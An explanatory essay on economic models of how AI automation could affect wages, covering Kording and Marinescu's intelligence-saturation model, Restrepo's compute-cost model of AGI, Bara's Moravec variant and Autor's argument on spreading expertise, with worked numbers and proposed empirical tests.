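Pay for physical work will then depend on two opposing effects. Cheaper cognitive work makes physical work more valuable when a product needs both. A restaurant with better purchasing and marketing, for example, can earn more from each cook. But former office workers will also apply for jobs as cooks, which pushes cooks' pay down. Handloom weavers felt both effects after machines began to spin yarn.

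Workers who left muscular work for work that required judgment often needed years of schooling, which limited how many could make the move. Many in-person jobs take only weeks to learn, so people leaving cognitive work could crowd into them much faster, although nursing and electrical work take far longer to learn.

### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers the rest. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. About 30 percent of American workers are in the physical sector by their main measure, which counts jobs that require using feet or legs.

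The economy combines the output of the two sectors, P and I, in the same kind of production function that Rendall used for brain and brawn:

output = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output, and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution between the sectors. Each sector has a production function of its own:

P = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

I = [s^(1−q) × M^q + (1 − s)^(1−q) × N^q]^(θ/q)

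K is the amount of machinery and buildings, M is the amount of AI, and L and N are the numbers of people in physical and intelligence work. The share of intelligence tasks done by AI is s. The exponents r and q determine how easily one input replaces another within each sector, and θ allows for diminishing returns to intelligence.

If the elasticity between the sectors is below 1, adding intelligence to a fixed amount of physical work raises output only up to a limit. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Kording's example in Penn Today is restacking books on a table. A smarter person might do it faster, but the speed of their hands limits how much faster.

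Kording and Marinescu assume that AI can replace people in intelligence tasks but machines don't take over physical jobs, and that all workers are equally able and can change sectors freely. They set the elasticity between the sectors at 0.6, a figure borrowed from estimates for labor and capital in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured it directly. They also chose two of the weights, τ and a, to illustrate wages that rise and then fall. Given these choices, they derive how wages respond to automation.

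### A worked case

With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, the wage works out to

wage = 0.06 × (output ÷ share of workers in physical jobs)^1.67

Wages therefore rise with automation as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce. The table shows the model's solutions at several stages of automation, with the amounts of AI and machinery held constant.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
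|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 14% | 48% | 2.34 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.97 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 72% | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 82% | 3.90 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.21 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.35 | 0.70 |

As automation rises from zero to 30 percent, output nearly quadruples while the physical workforce grows a little more than threefold, so the wage rises by a third. From there to full automation, output grows another 47 percent, but the physical workforce grows 66 percent and the wage falls 19 percent. Workers still end up earning slightly more than at the start, but they receive a much smaller share of output.

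The wage peaks when AI has taken over about 30 percent of intelligence tasks, but at 20 or 40 percent it is still within 1 percent of the peak. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* similarly puts the turning point at about a third.

The table is more useful for showing how the two effects interact than for predicting when wages peak. Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated about 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. If so, nearly all of the wage increase in the table came before generative AI. But with 14 percent of those tasks automated, the model predicts that 48 percent of workers are in physical jobs, when the actual share was about 30 percent.

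### What moves the turning point

The elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output mostly affects how far wages rise and fall. If it is 0.9, meaning people readily accept virtual services in place of in-person ones, wages rise by about half and then fall almost 60 percent from their peak, which still comes at about 30 percent automation. If it is 0.5, wages rise by about a quarter in the early stages, then stay roughly level and never fall by much.

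The timing depends more on how easily one intelligence task can replace another. This elasticity of substitution is 2.2 in the baseline. If it is lowered to 0.9, tasks AI can't yet do, such as checking its work, become bottlenecks, so the people who do them stay valuable for longer. Wages then peak at close to 60 percent automation, at twice their starting level. They still end up at 0.70, so they fall more steeply after the later peak.

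Wages don't have to fall at all. If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, they rise until automation is complete. They also keep rising in the baseline if the amount of AI doubles every two years and automation takes five years. When intelligence and physical work are complements, wages approach a limit even with unlimited AI. In the baseline, that limit is 4.8, more than seven times the starting wage.

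More machinery and buildings would also raise wages. Marinescu compares the crowding of physical jobs to adding more and more drivers for the same number of cars. Doubling the physical capital in the baseline raises the wage at full automation from 0.70 to 0.94, which is above the original peak. Wages are therefore most likely to fall if AI takes over office tasks faster than companies can build clinics, workshops and restaurants for the displaced workers.

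*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the time displaced workers spend searching for jobs in other occupations. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, yet nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point.

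### Testing the two-sector model

Kording and Marinescu offer a clear test. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. If automation lowered wages while that share held steady or grew, the model would be wrong. (Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, wrote that the share has to rise, which is the opposite of what their equations imply.)

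Research from early 2025 found that physical occupations such as food preparation were declining relative to other occupations, because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly. Under the model, this meant that wages were not at risk of falling at that time. But American white-collar employment has fallen since 2023 while other employment has grown, so the model's condition for a fall in wages now appears to hold. White-collar jobs only roughly match the model's intelligence sector, though, and the condition makes a fall in wages possible but not certain.

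A second test is whether pay stays equal across the two sectors, as it should if workers can move freely. According to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report on American wages, economists at the investment firm Apollo found that real pay in occupations highly exposed to AI has grown 6.7 percentage points less since 2023 than in less exposed ones. If that gap is real and lasts, workers are not moving freely enough to close it. But only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. The economist Ben Zipperer also pointed out that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers, so part of the gap could come from pay gains in less exposed occupations.

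The model can't predict the premium for cognitive skill, because everyone in it is equally skilled and earns the same wage. But it suggests that a premium could survive where people have to use their skill in person. A surgeon would still earn extra for her judgment because she has to use it in an operating room, while an equally good analyst working remotely would compete directly with AI.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

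Restrepo's model of artificial general intelligence makes a stronger assumption, that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines. It also assumes that computing power will keep growing without limit and that markets are competitive. The model's conclusions follow from these three assumptions.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live entertainment is probably supplementary. He proves that computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one essential task, its output would stay fixed while output of everything else kept growing, and automating it would become worth almost any amount of computing.

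In the long run, a person's pay is then

wage = A × C

where A is what one more unit of computing adds to output, and C is the computing needed to do the most demanding work that person can do. Suppose a unit of computing earns $10,000 a year. If replacing a bookkeeper takes three units and replacing an electrician takes nine, the bookkeeper earns $30,000 and the electrician $90,000. Skills would no longer earn a premium because few people have them or because they take long to learn. They would earn one if computers found them expensive to copy.

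People who do supplementary work earn less than this amount, because companies would automate the work if it paid more. So people could keep doing jobs in hospitality or the arts indefinitely without their pay rising.

Restrepo's model also predicts that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they had produced before, and earn their old wages, so in an efficient market workers as a whole can't earn less. Individual skills can still lose value. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with data centers for land and energy, its workers could end up poorer. Horses were in that position because the land that grew their feed had other uses.

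The lower limit on pay depends on Restrepo's assumption that the computing needed for each task can fall over time, but only to a fixed amount above zero. In the example, if better software cut the computing needed to replace the bookkeeper from three units to 0.03, the wage would drop to $300 unless computing became more valuable. AI is still getting cheaper so quickly that there is no sign yet of where that minimum amount of computing is.

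### Gradual and sudden falls

Restrepo describes two paths to this long-run outcome. If computing is scarce, companies automate a task only when it becomes worth the expense, starting with the tasks that need the least computing. Workers move gradually to their remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If automation is limited by AI's abilities instead, companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it. When a worker's last task is automated, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

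The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI's abilities are currently the main constraint. If that continues, a profession's pay could hold up for years and then fall suddenly. Pay could even rise before the fall, because the profession's members would be doing the only part of the work that AI can't.

Labor's share of income also falls toward zero in Restrepo's model, because computing capacity grows while the population stays fixed. That could take a long time. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains have 80,000 times the computers' combined capacity. If copying a person's work takes as much computing as the brain uses, computing capacity would have to double about 16 times before the model implied a labor share below half.

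American workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, 凤凰网 reports. Some researchers attribute the decline to decades of earlier automation, and these numbers are not evidence that Restrepo's long-run outcome is arriving.

The model describes a distant limit, so few observations today could contradict it. The clearest evidence against it would be workers who, with no law or license protecting them, kept earning far more than the cost of an AI that did the same work equally well. If total real wages fell below their pre-AGI level, that would also count against the model and would suggest that land, energy or market power matters more than Restrepo assumes.

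### If physical work needs far more computing

Restrepo's model allows tasks to differ in how much computing they need, but it doesn't assume that physical tasks generally need more. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds that assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy, and do well at logic, which people find hard. Bara therefore assumes that replacing an hour of human physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work.

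The dates in his example come from one calculation:

years until automation = ln(computing needed ÷ computing available now) ÷ 0.2

Bara assumes that 10^22 operations a year are available now and that this amount grows by 22 percent a year. Replacing the example's 1 billion hours of cognitive work takes 10^23 operations, ten times the current amount, which is reached in 11.5 years. Replacing the same amount of physical work takes 10^30, 100 million times the current amount, which is reached in 92.1 years. Between those two points, people do only physical work. They receive half of the economy's income because Bara gives the two kinds of work equal weight.

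The order of events follows from the 10-million-fold gap, but the dates depend on numbers that could easily be very different. If computing doubled every year, cognitive work would take about 3 years to automate and physical work about 27. The example also seems to contain a unit error. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI computers can perform 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 as the total for a year, which has about 32 million seconds. With only that error corrected, there would already be enough computing to automate the cognitive work, and the physical work would follow in about 6 years.

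However, the example covers only about 500,000 full-time workers. For a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, with the corrected units, physical work would take about 50 years. The figures of 11.5 and 92 years are therefore best read as an illustration of a long gap, not as estimates of its length.

Bara's table also shows labor's share of income at zero by year 100. Under Restrepo's formula, though, the share would decline gradually after year 92. In year 100, people would still supply about 17 percent of the economy's effective computing and earn about the same share of its income.

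In Bara's example, people permanently keep half of all income if some essential physical task can't be automated at any cost. Their pay also keeps growing, because output is the square root of cognitive work times physical work, so quadrupling cognitive work doubles both output and wages. Wages level off in Kording and Marinescu's model because it uses an elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work of 0.6, while Bara uses 1. Whether physical workers share in AI's growth indefinitely therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured.

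If cheap, reliable robots arrive in construction, care or repair within a few years of AI taking over office work, that would count against Bara's variant. The rapid progress of robots in 2026 makes a gap of many decades between the two less plausible than it looked a year earlier.

### Expertise for more workers

David Autor argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let many more people do work now reserved for highly trained experts. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool might take over some decisions that only doctors make today. Autor says this could happen if people use AI well, but does not predict that it will.

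If he is right, the premium for elite expertise would shrink while pay for people with intermediate training rose. AI would replace only part of what an expert knows, so the nurse would still need to know enough to examine the patient, notice when the tool was wrong and act on its answer. The experiment in Argentina fits this account, but the data on software developers do not.

Opening a job to more people can also lower the pay of those already in it, as it did for inventory clerks. Nurses who used an AI tool to take over doctors' decisions would gain at first, but they could lose that advantage if the tool became good enough for people with little training to use. According to 凤凰网, Autor warns that knowing an occupation is exposed to AI isn't enough to predict its wages.

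Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann use a model that tracks which tasks a technology automates. The Minneapolis Fed reports that in their analysis, workers in occupations with a lot of record processing gain on average when AI takes it over, because they can spend more time on their other tasks. Freund and Mann also find that people differ more in their skill at analyzing records than at routine physical tasks, so automating record analysis could take a larger advantage away from the people who are best at it.

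Autor's argument implies that workers with intermediate training will take on a growing share of expert work and earn more for it. The argument would be wrong if hospitals and law firms instead gave that work directly to AI and hired fewer nurses and paralegals as well as fewer doctors and lawyers. Weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI is an early warning that it may be wrong, although the cause is disputed and many of those jobs are not the middle-skill ones Autor has in mind.

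### New tasks

Past automation also created new kinds of work. Autor and three colleagues found in *New Frontiers* that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Kording and Marinescu's model can include such work as new tasks for people, which lower the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI does 50 of 100 intelligence tasks and people then gain 25 new ones, the automated share drops from 50 to 40 percent.

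New tasks protect wages only if people are better than AI at them for a reasonable time. In 1950, people had to design, sell and repair a new kind of machine because no existing machine could learn those jobs. A general AI model might be able to do a new office job as soon as the job exists. Under Restrepo's assumptions it eventually could, so new tasks would delay the fall in pay but not prevent it.

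Two useful measures would be how many people work in occupations created since 2022 and how much of that work AI does within a few years. If companies kept inventing new tasks but hired few people to do them, new tasks would no longer protect workers as they have in the past.

### Demand for human service

Some people may insist on a human teacher, nurse or waiter no matter what machines can do. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still choose a human. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

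His examples are persuasive for services that people buy for the result, such as a correct diagnosis, but less so for services in which the other person is part of what the customer wants, such as live music or a chat with a friendly bartender. If people accept no substitute for these latter services and spend more on them as they get richer, human service plays the same role as Bara's impossible physical task, and workers keep a permanent share of income.

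The extra demand needed is large, though. If 30 percent of workers now do physical work and half of the others joined them, that share would rise to 65 percent. Pay would fall unless customers wanted more than twice as much in-person work at current wages. Income from AI could create that demand, but only if it reached people who wanted to spend it on human company and care.

As AI makes other things cheaper, in-person services should take up a larger share of spending, and the people who provide them should earn more. If customers instead switched to AI tutors, therapists and companions as soon as these cost less than human ones, virtual and in-person services would be closer substitutes than Kording and Marinescu assume, and demand for human service would be too weak to support wages.
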